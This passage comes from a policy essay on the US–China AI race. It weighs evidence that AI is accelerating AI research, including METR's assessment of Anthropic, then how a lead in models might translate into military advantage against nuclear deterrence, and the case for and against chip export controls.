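| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 13% slower |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.00 | None |
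| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 9% faster |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 44% faster |

The evidence therefore fits either fading or explosive progress. Research inputs are also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total inputs are growing faster than threefold, the same algorithmic progress implies a lower *r*.

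Even an *r* above 1 might not be enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. The simple model assumes that doubling *A* also doubles the amount of research that AI can do, but Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption. They measure AI capabilities with Epoch AI's index, which rises about 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. If *r* is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 6.5 points also raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

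They then estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained roughly 16 points since February 2025, so this works out to about 9% per point, or 60% of what is needed. To pass the threshold with the same 16-point gain, the engineers would have to be roughly ten times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the effect of each additional point to increase, since newer models can do more of a researcher's job. Their September 2026 result is therefore evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration up to that time, but they say one could begin soon.

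### What outside researchers found at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published newer evidence in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

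METR found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that about 80% of it came from AI, but considered this number very uncertain.

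The result is sensitive to METR's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

METR identified other possible errors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The benchmarks cover tasks whose results are easy to verify, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look too fast by comparison. Outsiders can't easily judge these problems because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

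METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so they don't seem to have been looking for this result. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

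### How much of the research AI does

Other measures of AI's contribution show rapid growth, but they are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic classifies its research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that the share led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's ratings came from its own models, and leading a task doesn't mean choosing which research to pursue. Staff told METR that AI still contributes mainly by assisting human researchers.

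Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

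Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, this doubling would pass the 15% threshold only if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher on the index. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

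AI's contribution may be quite recent. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* by forecastingaifutures. The model's improvement was unusually large, so a jump in scores alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. METR similarly thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

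According to therandomarchivist, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "High" rating for AI self-improvement in November. In one test, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut training time by about 43%, compared with 15% for the weaker GPT-6.2 Sol. The experiments were short and used an H100, so they don't show that Astra could do the same for a frontier model.

All six forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. But therandomarchivist reports that they changed their forecast mainly because of METR's investigation, so their new forecast adds little independent evidence.

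### A faster leader is not yet a runaway leader

METR's finding is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. An acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without more people, chips or other inputs, and Anthropic has kept adding them. AI can double the speed of research even if the resulting improvements are too small to double it again.

The doubling could also be a temporary spurt. Suppose training has two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to nothing, the total falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs. Progress would then slow until AI learned to do the harder part.

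AI might also get better at AI research without improving as much at other work. American models could then pull far ahead in coding and mathematics while their lead in, say, running a factory stayed much the same. This kind of snowballing advantage would matter less to the balance of power between countries, at least until progress spread to other fields.

Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent progress over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view several times during the investigation and has little confidence in its conclusion.

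### Whether China is falling further behind

For the lead to snowball, American developers have to speed up more than Chinese ones. Suppose American models were six months ahead in October 2025, and American progress then doubled in speed while Chinese progress continued at the same pace. A year later, China would need another 18 months to reach the level American models had reached by then. The usual measure, which counts how long ago American models were at China's current level, would show a lag of only nine months, because American developers would have covered the same ground in half the time.

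The measured lag has not grown this much. IFP put it at about 6.5 months in October 2026, close to the average from 2023 to 2025. There are several possible explanations:

- **Unreleased models.** The lag compares public models, but METR included internal ones. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.
- **A smaller acceleration elsewhere.** If American developers as a group sped up only 1.4 times, the measured lag would rise from six months to less than eight, which is hard to distinguish from no change.
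- **Faster Chinese progress.** Chinese developers may also have sped up, by using AI in their own research or by distilling better American models.

Chinese companies want to automate research. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to catch up with Anthropic in self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). These ambitions don't show how much AI is already speeding up Chinese research, but they make it unlikely that only American companies will benefit from automated research.

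Revenue could widen the gap in compute, because better models bring in money to buy more chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already visible in individual companies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. But investors still fund much of AI companies' spending, so revenue alone doesn't determine how many chips they can buy.

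### Limits on compute, data and electricity

Even excellent AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used the rest. If automated researchers produce ideas faster than the company can test them, most of the additional ideas will have to wait. One attempt to measure how far research labour can replace compute for experiments was inconclusive.

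Eth and Davidson consider this objection, along with the months it takes to train a new model. They think a runaway feedback loop could still occur, because developers could find ways around both problems. They note that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore run more experiments as its software improved.

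Better judgement could also save compute by helping AI choose the right experiments. On TasteVal, a benchmark of this skill, performance measured by experimental compute recently doubled about every three months, according to therandomarchivist. But the quality models could achieve with a fixed budget took 14.6 months to double. The slower figure may be a better guide to what automated research can do when chips are scarce.

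A shortage of compute would slow an intelligence explosion in both countries, making the gap in their capabilities less likely to grow. But if experiments limit the pace of research, the country with more chips can test more ideas. The shortage therefore makes the American lead time more likely to grow, provided China can't copy the results.

Some algorithms may also be of little use without enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year at large scale, compared with 1.5 at small scale. They illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms don't help until the developer gets more compute.

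Suppose both countries have all the algorithms they can use, and the leader has 16 times as much training compute. In the extreme model, each country's capability is then *T*², so the leader's is 256 times as high, and stealing more algorithms wouldn't help the follower. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest the pattern could also have arisen because developers expected to keep adding chips and so found methods that suit large scale. Chinese developers have more reason to look for methods that work well with fewer chips.

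Data could become another bottleneck, particularly if much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Electricity, capital and public opposition could also become bottlenecks. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. China has plenty of cheap energy, so a shortage of electricity would probably hurt the leader more than the follower.

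If software eventually approaches a fundamental limit, the capability gap will start to close, because the leader will have little left to discover while the follower will still be improving. China could remain behind because it has fewer chips to run its models on, but the software lead would be temporary.

### Copying, theft and secrecy

Copying weakens the two-country example more than any of these limits does. If Chinese developers learned every American method four months after its discovery, their algorithms would never be more than about four months behind, however fast American research became. The developers would still have fewer chips to run those algorithms on. Stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher would help China more than copying methods, because the stolen model could start doing research there.

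Anthropic clearly thinks its methods would help others. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others a roadmap (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic also has commercial reasons for secrecy, but those reasons also depend on competitors being able to use the information.

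Secrecy makes snowballing more plausible. Chinese developers can't distil a model that its owner never releases, so an American company could use its best models for research and release weaker ones. But it would then give up revenue from its best products, which it needs to buy chips. Theft would also remain possible, since the weights have to be stored somewhere.

### A leader that slows down

American companies might also choose to move more slowly than they could. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, but wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. If they slow down by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects will pull ahead (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

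A complete pause would use up the lead month by month. If the United States led by six months and paused for four, its lead would fall to two months, provided China continued at its previous pace. But slowing down needn't shorten the lead. If American developers were moving twice as fast as Chinese ones, they could halve their pace without losing lead time. China might also slow down, because its developers would have fewer new American models to distil.

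## Military use: whether better AI models bring dominance

Amodei wants democracies to use a lead in AI to gain military superiority. Better models alone won't give them that superiority. Someone has to find a capability with a military use, build it into working weapons or tools, and supply enough of them to affect a war. The advantage then has to survive the enemy's countermeasures, and the government has to turn it into a political result, such as a victory or a concession.

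Suppose a new model recognises camouflaged vehicles better than any earlier one. An army gains nothing until engineers put the model into drones. A hundred such drones might win a skirmish, but a war could require many thousands. If the enemy learns to jam the drones, much of the advantage disappears. Even an enemy that loses most of its vehicles may refuse to surrender.

Anthropic expects that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating swarms, the regime that controls the model will be able to field that ability in "weeks, not years".

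A lead in AI models can carry over to weapons even if both countries are slow to field them. If both need two years to turn a model into a weapon, the country whose models are six months ahead still gets the weapon six months earlier. But its rival has two years to learn what is coming and prepare a defence, and six months may be too short to build many weapons.

### How long the steps take

Anthropic's claim fits cyber operations best. An attacker needs no factory, and many targets are already online. Even before AI could write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), people took a median of only 22 days to write one after finding a suitable flaw, according to RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017).

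Software for planning operations or analysing intelligence takes longer, because engineers have to connect it to secret networks and military data. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. Many gave suppliers only three to six months. In the United States, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

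New weapons take much longer to field. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that the Pentagon's major weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first capability. Cheap drones take less time, but the Pentagon has struggled with those too. In August 2023, it set up a programme called Replicator to field thousands within two years, but by the deadline it had reportedly fielded only hundreds.

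An army that already has the drones could install a better model in them much faster. Anthropic could therefore be right about swarms and targeting too, if the drones exist and their processors can run the new model.

Countermeasures can appear within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the American satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell was about 70% effective when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% effective six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Secret software flaws have lasted longer, almost seven years on average according to Ablon and Bogart, but AI will probably shorten this because defenders can search for flaws with the same kinds of models as attackers.

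These cases suggest rough times for each step:

| | Cyber tool | Planning or intelligence software | New weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a model into a working tool | Days to weeks | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 12 years |
| Fielding it at scale | Weeks to months | 1 to 18 months | Years |
| Enemy countermeasures | Weeks to years | Probably months | Weeks to years |

With a six-month lead, a country would have time for a large cyber campaign. With 12 months, it could probably also put better software into its command centres and existing drones. With 24 months, it could build many simple drones if it had the factories. None of these leads is long enough to design and build a new class of submarine or a national missile defence at the usual pace.

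Anthropic expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, turning a lead in models into a lead across military technology. New weapons could then take less time to design. The leading country would still have to test them, build factories and train people to use them, and AI would probably speed up those steps less.

### If China had built Mythos Preview first

Anthropic illustrates the danger with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Using it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

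Later events give some idea of how long this advantage would have lasted. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer found in September, five months after Mythos Preview's release, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee does not name the developer, which may have an interest in emphasising Chinese progress, but government evaluators had found similar gaps between earlier models.

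AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best American models at cyber tasks and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about five. In 2025, it had found gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's cyber abilities matched those of an American model released four months earlier, while its overall abilities matched those of one released six months earlier.

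A follower can therefore be closer to the leader in one militarily useful skill, such as hacking, than in general ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them at building exploits.

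American developers have more compute, so they would probably have matched a Chinese Mythos in five months or less. That is still long enough to break into many networks, and intruders can leave hidden access that still works after the original flaw is fixed. But a Chinese Mythos would have added to an existing threat, because Chinese hackers had already penetrated American telecommunications and infrastructure networks in the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon campaigns before Mythos existed.

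A government that has hacked into a rival's power grid gets a political result only if it uses that access or credibly threatens to. Shutting down the grid could do great harm, but it would also reveal the intrusion and invite retaliation. American developers had the real Mythos Preview for those five months, and there is no public sign that the US government used it to win concessions from China. This is weak evidence, because American cyberattacks would be secret and Anthropic first shared the model for defensive work. But it fits the view that a short lead in cyber tools doesn't automatically change a rival's conduct.

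A country or criminal group can also do damage without the best model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committee cites reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

### How the Chinese and American militaries use AI

The PLA wants commercial AI models for many purposes. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe PLA requests that name DeepSeek. One unit wanted a system for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another wanted a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training system that could use DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack".

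The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek, though Chinese institutions disagreed about how useful these tools were. A Reuters review in the *Taipei Times* (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in Jamestown's research.

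These requests don't establish that the PLA has working systems. Anthropic goes further by referring to DeepSeek models "deployed" to coordinate swarms. Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether the requests led to tools that the PLA adopted. Most budgets were small, which suggests experiments, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system.

The requests show that the PLA wants AI to help officers make decisions, partly because it doubts their abilities. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others concerned detecting ships and submarines, where the United States has an advantage.

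In January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered its AI office to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also planned to give its three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American models. It wanted first demonstrations of seven projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for planning battles, within six months.

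These are targets too, and the department has missed earlier ones. Forecast International notes that this was its third AI strategy in four years. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, has said the department historically used too little AI.

A military that fields models faster can make up for its country's lag in developing them. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones and the PLA takes four months to field a new model. Its newest fielded model is as good as the best American model of ten months ago. If the US military takes 18 months to field a model, as in the GPT-4 case, its fielded models are eight months behind China's. If it meets its 30-day target, they are nine months ahead.

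| American lead in models | Lead in the field, if the US takes 18 months | Lead in the field, if the US takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −8 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | −2 months | 15 months |
| 24 months | 10 months | 27 months |

The 18-month figure comes from one top-secret system, and the PLA's four-month figure assumes that suppliers meet contract deadlines, which they may not. Either military may be faster or slower than these figures. Still, cutting the American delay from 18 months to one would add 17 months to the American lead in deployed AI, more than most export-control proposals could plausibly add to the lead in models.

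### Whether China would pull ahead at parity

Amodei thinks China could pull ahead if the US and China had equally good AI, because of China's talent, capital, military focus and industrial base. He also mentions "military-strategic advantages" without explaining them. Geography could be one, since Taiwan is less than 200 kilometres from China, while American forces would have to cross the Pacific.

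There is a strong case that China's factories and suppliers could matter more in a long war than a small difference in software. Chan (2026) told Congress that China's Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. He said American companies have some of the best robotics models but may struggle to match Chinese production. DJI, another Chinese company, sold so many cheap drones in the United States that police forces and federal agencies came to rely on them.

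Cheap models may also strengthen Chinese industry. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China's open-weight models attract many users, whose work helps improve the models, and the better models attract more users. Chinese manufacturers could then use these models in their factories.

The evidence on capital, by contrast, favours the United States. American technology companies are spending several times as much on AI infrastructure as Chinese ones, and the American defence budget is much larger than China's official one. China has spent more on internal security than on defence for several years, according to Probasco and colleagues, so some of the AI the state buys will be used to watch its own citizens.

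There is little direct evidence that the PLA uses China's talent better. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of 2,857 AI contract awards, found that state-owned companies and research institutions with longstanding military ties still led. Newer commercial suppliers also won contracts, but many PLA requests exclude companies less than three years old.

China's government can put more pressure on its companies to do military work than the US government can. The Pentagon wants contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI because companies can otherwise set their own limits. But its January strategy makes it hard to argue that the United States is neglecting military AI.

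China would keep its factories and any edge in adoption even if American models were slightly better, which is a problem for Amodei's argument about an American lead. Suppose these advantages would make China's armed forces 1.5 times as effective as America's if both countries had equally good models. Better models would then have to make American forces more than 1.5 times as effective for the United States to pull ahead. Nobody knows whether a lead of six or 12 months would have that large an effect.

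The two claims can both be true, because a large enough lead in models could outweigh China's factories. But those factories strengthen the case for a large American lead and weaken the case that a modest one would bring dominance. Anthropic partly concedes this when it says that faster adoption could make up for weaker models.

### Ding on the spread of technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, throughout its economy than from inventing it first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares three industrial revolutions. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy because its industries adopted machine tools more widely. Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips in the 1980s, but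 American industries made wider use of computers.

Ding attributes these differences largely to training. The United States had many ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt machine tools to different industries, and this mattered more than having the best scientists. For AI, the equivalent would be many engineers who can adapt a model to a port or a supply depot.

Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), which uses electricity as its main example. Electricity changed many parts of warfare, including communications and the control of weapons, but this took decades. Countries whose civilian industry had widely adopted electricity were better able to use it in war. If AI follows this pattern, having the best model a few months early will matter much less than years of broad adoption.

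However, Ding's work undermines the parity premise when applied to China. He argued in 2023 that China was much worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, and that people who look only at its inventions overestimate its power. Chan is more positive about Chinese adoption, especially in manufacturing. If Ding is right, the United States might keep an advantage even if China's models were equally good.

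AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to be rewired and often rebuilt to benefit from electric motors, whereas a company can start using a new model the day it comes out. AI could also help companies adapt by rewriting old software and training staff. The history of electricity is therefore a better guide to robots and weapons than to office work or hacking.

### What it would take to overcome nuclear weapons

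Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's work on national security policy, told the Senate that American military leadership may depend on winning at the AI frontier. Military leadership is much less than a decisive strategic advantage, because to dominate China completely, the United States would also have to overcome China's nuclear weapons.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explained that fear of nuclear retaliation has long made it hard for states to impose their political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals. This deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker could try to remove that ability by destroying the rival's weapons before launch, disabling the systems that order a launch, or intercepting the missiles in flight.

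Missiles on trucks are hard to destroy because they move. AI could help an attacker find them by combining satellite images, radio signals and other data. But the attacker also has to know where a launcher will be when the warhead arrives. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour during the attacking missile's 30-minute flight, it could end up anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Roads and terrain limit where it can go, but tunnels and decoys make it harder to find.

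An attacker would also need to find nearly all of the launchers. Suppose a country has 100 of them, and an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one independently. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and on average five survive. For a 90% chance of destroying all of them, the attack would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each launcher. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a single breakthrough in tracking could expose every launcher, or a good decoy could work against every sensor.

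Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies rely mainly on sound. AI can pick out faint signals from ocean noise, but it needs data from sensors close enough to detect them. Covering large areas of ocean with new sensors could take years, even if the software took weeks. The PLA has requested AI systems to find submarines in sonar data. China's own submarines tend to be easier to detect than American ones. Better detection could therefore hurt China more, although China also has missiles on land.

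A cyberattack on command systems might stop a launch order without destroying any weapons. An early lead in hacking would be most useful for this kind of attack. But states can isolate these systems from the internet and prepare for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government. An attacker couldn't rehearse against the real system and might not find out that the attack had failed until missiles launched.

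Missile defence could stop some of the surviving weapons. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, built mainly to stop a small attack from a country like North Korea. If 20 Chinese warheads survived a first strike, the defence would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each one to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but the United States would still have to build many more interceptors and sensors. China could respond by adding warheads, which may cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

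Some analysts think new technology is already weakening second-strike capability. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. A RAND report quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) found that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles could seriously undermine a state's sense of security. A state that fears losing its second-strike capability could build more weapons or attack first, even if that capability is still intact.

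Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, and the calculations above support them. Lieber and Press show that a first strike could destroy a larger share of an arsenal than it once could, but an attacker that values its own cities would have to be nearly certain that almost none of the weapons would survive. A country that feared such an attack could also disperse its launchers, add decoys or prepare to launch at the first warning. Most of these steps are quicker than building a new network of undersea sensors, but being ready to launch that quickly would make an accidental war more likely.

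Very advanced AI might still produce a weapon that nobody has thought of. RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025) list a sudden "wonder weapon" among the main problems that human-level AI could create for national security. They also consider a slower shift in power as armed forces adopt AI, and note that adopting a technology has often mattered more in military history than inventing it. This slower shift might let the country leading in AI win conventional battles, steal secrets and outproduce its rivals. It might still be unable to disarm China, whose nuclear weapons would then continue to deter an invasion.

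### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For four years, only the United States had the most powerful weapon in the world. That was twice the longest lead that Anthropic considers possible in AI.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb didn't let the United States control Soviet conduct. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and imposed communist governments across Eastern Europe. Czechoslovak communists took power with Soviet support in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air for almost a year and did not try to force their way through. Stalin eventually lifted the blockade, and the bomb may have helped deter him from attacking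 Western Europe, although nobody can know whether he would have attacked without it.

This is partly because the United States was slow to turn its invention into a usable force. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. None was assembled, and assembling one took 39 people more than two days. In early 1948, only about 30 American bombers could carry them.

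Even a larger arsenal might not have been decisive. In May 1949, an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Stalin could have responded with ground forces even without a bomb.

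The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later, with help from spies inside the American project. A government that plans to use an AI lead before it runs out could also overestimate how long it will last.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways that make a lead in AI look more valuable. The bomb had one main use, and it was so destructive that Truman had good reason not to use it over access to Berlin. A government could use AI every day for spying, hacking or weapons design without starting a major war. A country with enough chips could also run thousands of copies of a new model at once, whereas each early bomb needed scarce plutonium or uranium. Unlike bombs, AI may help build better versions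 of itself, so the capability gap could grow much faster than it did in the 1940s.

In another respect, a country with a lead in AI would be in a weaker position than the United States was in 1945. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949, whereas China had more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024, according to the Pentagon, and some of its missiles can reach American cities.

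## Whether restriction protects the lead or speeds up a Chinese chip industry

Export controls could protect the American lead for a few years but weaken it later. When a Chinese company can't buy Nvidia's chips, it has to look for Chinese ones, and the money it spends on them helps Chinese chipmakers catch up. Some people therefore want the United States to sell China more chips. Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese chipmakers already have more customers than they can supply, and that they lack chipmaking machines and memory.

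### The case for selling

Jensen Huang and David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, are the best-known advocates of selling chips to China. Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Under the controls, Huawei gets customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. It can spend the revenue on designing better chips, and investors have more reason to pay for new factories. Eventually Huawei might compete with Nvidia in other countries too.

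American companies also lose money they could spend on research. Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for CFR.

The last argument for selling chips to China concerns software. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and have to rework their code before it runs well on Huawei's chips. While Chinese developers use CUDA, they have little reason to fix the bugs in Huawei's platform, CANN. If they have to switch, their work improves CANN for everyone who uses it. Advocates of selling also hope that Chinese dependence will give the United States leverage, since it could threaten to stop supplies.

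The argument about revenue depends on Nvidia having chips to spare. McGuire wrote that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand, and the Institute for Progress pointed out that older chips made for China need much of the same memory as newer chips for American customers. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else.

The leverage is also weaker than it sounds, because chips keep working for years after their buyer loses access to new ones. A cut-off would slow the growth of China's computing power, but China would keep the chips it already had.

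### What limits Chinese chipmakers

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls of October 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for chipmakers in 2014, and in 2015 it made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan. Huawei had already designed an AI chip, which TSMC made in Taiwan until the first Trump administration stopped the production in 2020.

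The controls may still have made China try harder to build its own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened. But ChatGPT came out a month after the first controls, and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere, so the timing doesn't show that the controls caused the acceleration.

Huawei's main problem in 2026 is memory. An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that supplies it with data. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, using memory from several sources:

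| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower, cheaper memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

On these figures, a third of Huawei's chips rely on foreign memory, and only about a sixth use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year.

Huawei has a similar problem with logic dies. According to SemiAnalysis' 2025 report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, TSMC made more than 2.9 million of them for Huawei in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out within nine months, but thought the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would then have enough capacity to replace TSMC, leaving memory as the bottleneck.

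However, SMIC's dies are worse because it lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best mass-production process fits only half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own version of these lithography machines until after 2030.

Huawei can compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of usable dies is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area in square centimetres. If *D* is 0.2, about 26% of dies would be usable at 6.65 square centimetres, the size in Huawei's 910C, and about 45% at 4 square centimetres, the size in its newer Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason.

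If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, more customers can't raise its output this year. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, concluded that selling H200s would increase China's compute and probably do little to slow its chip industry.

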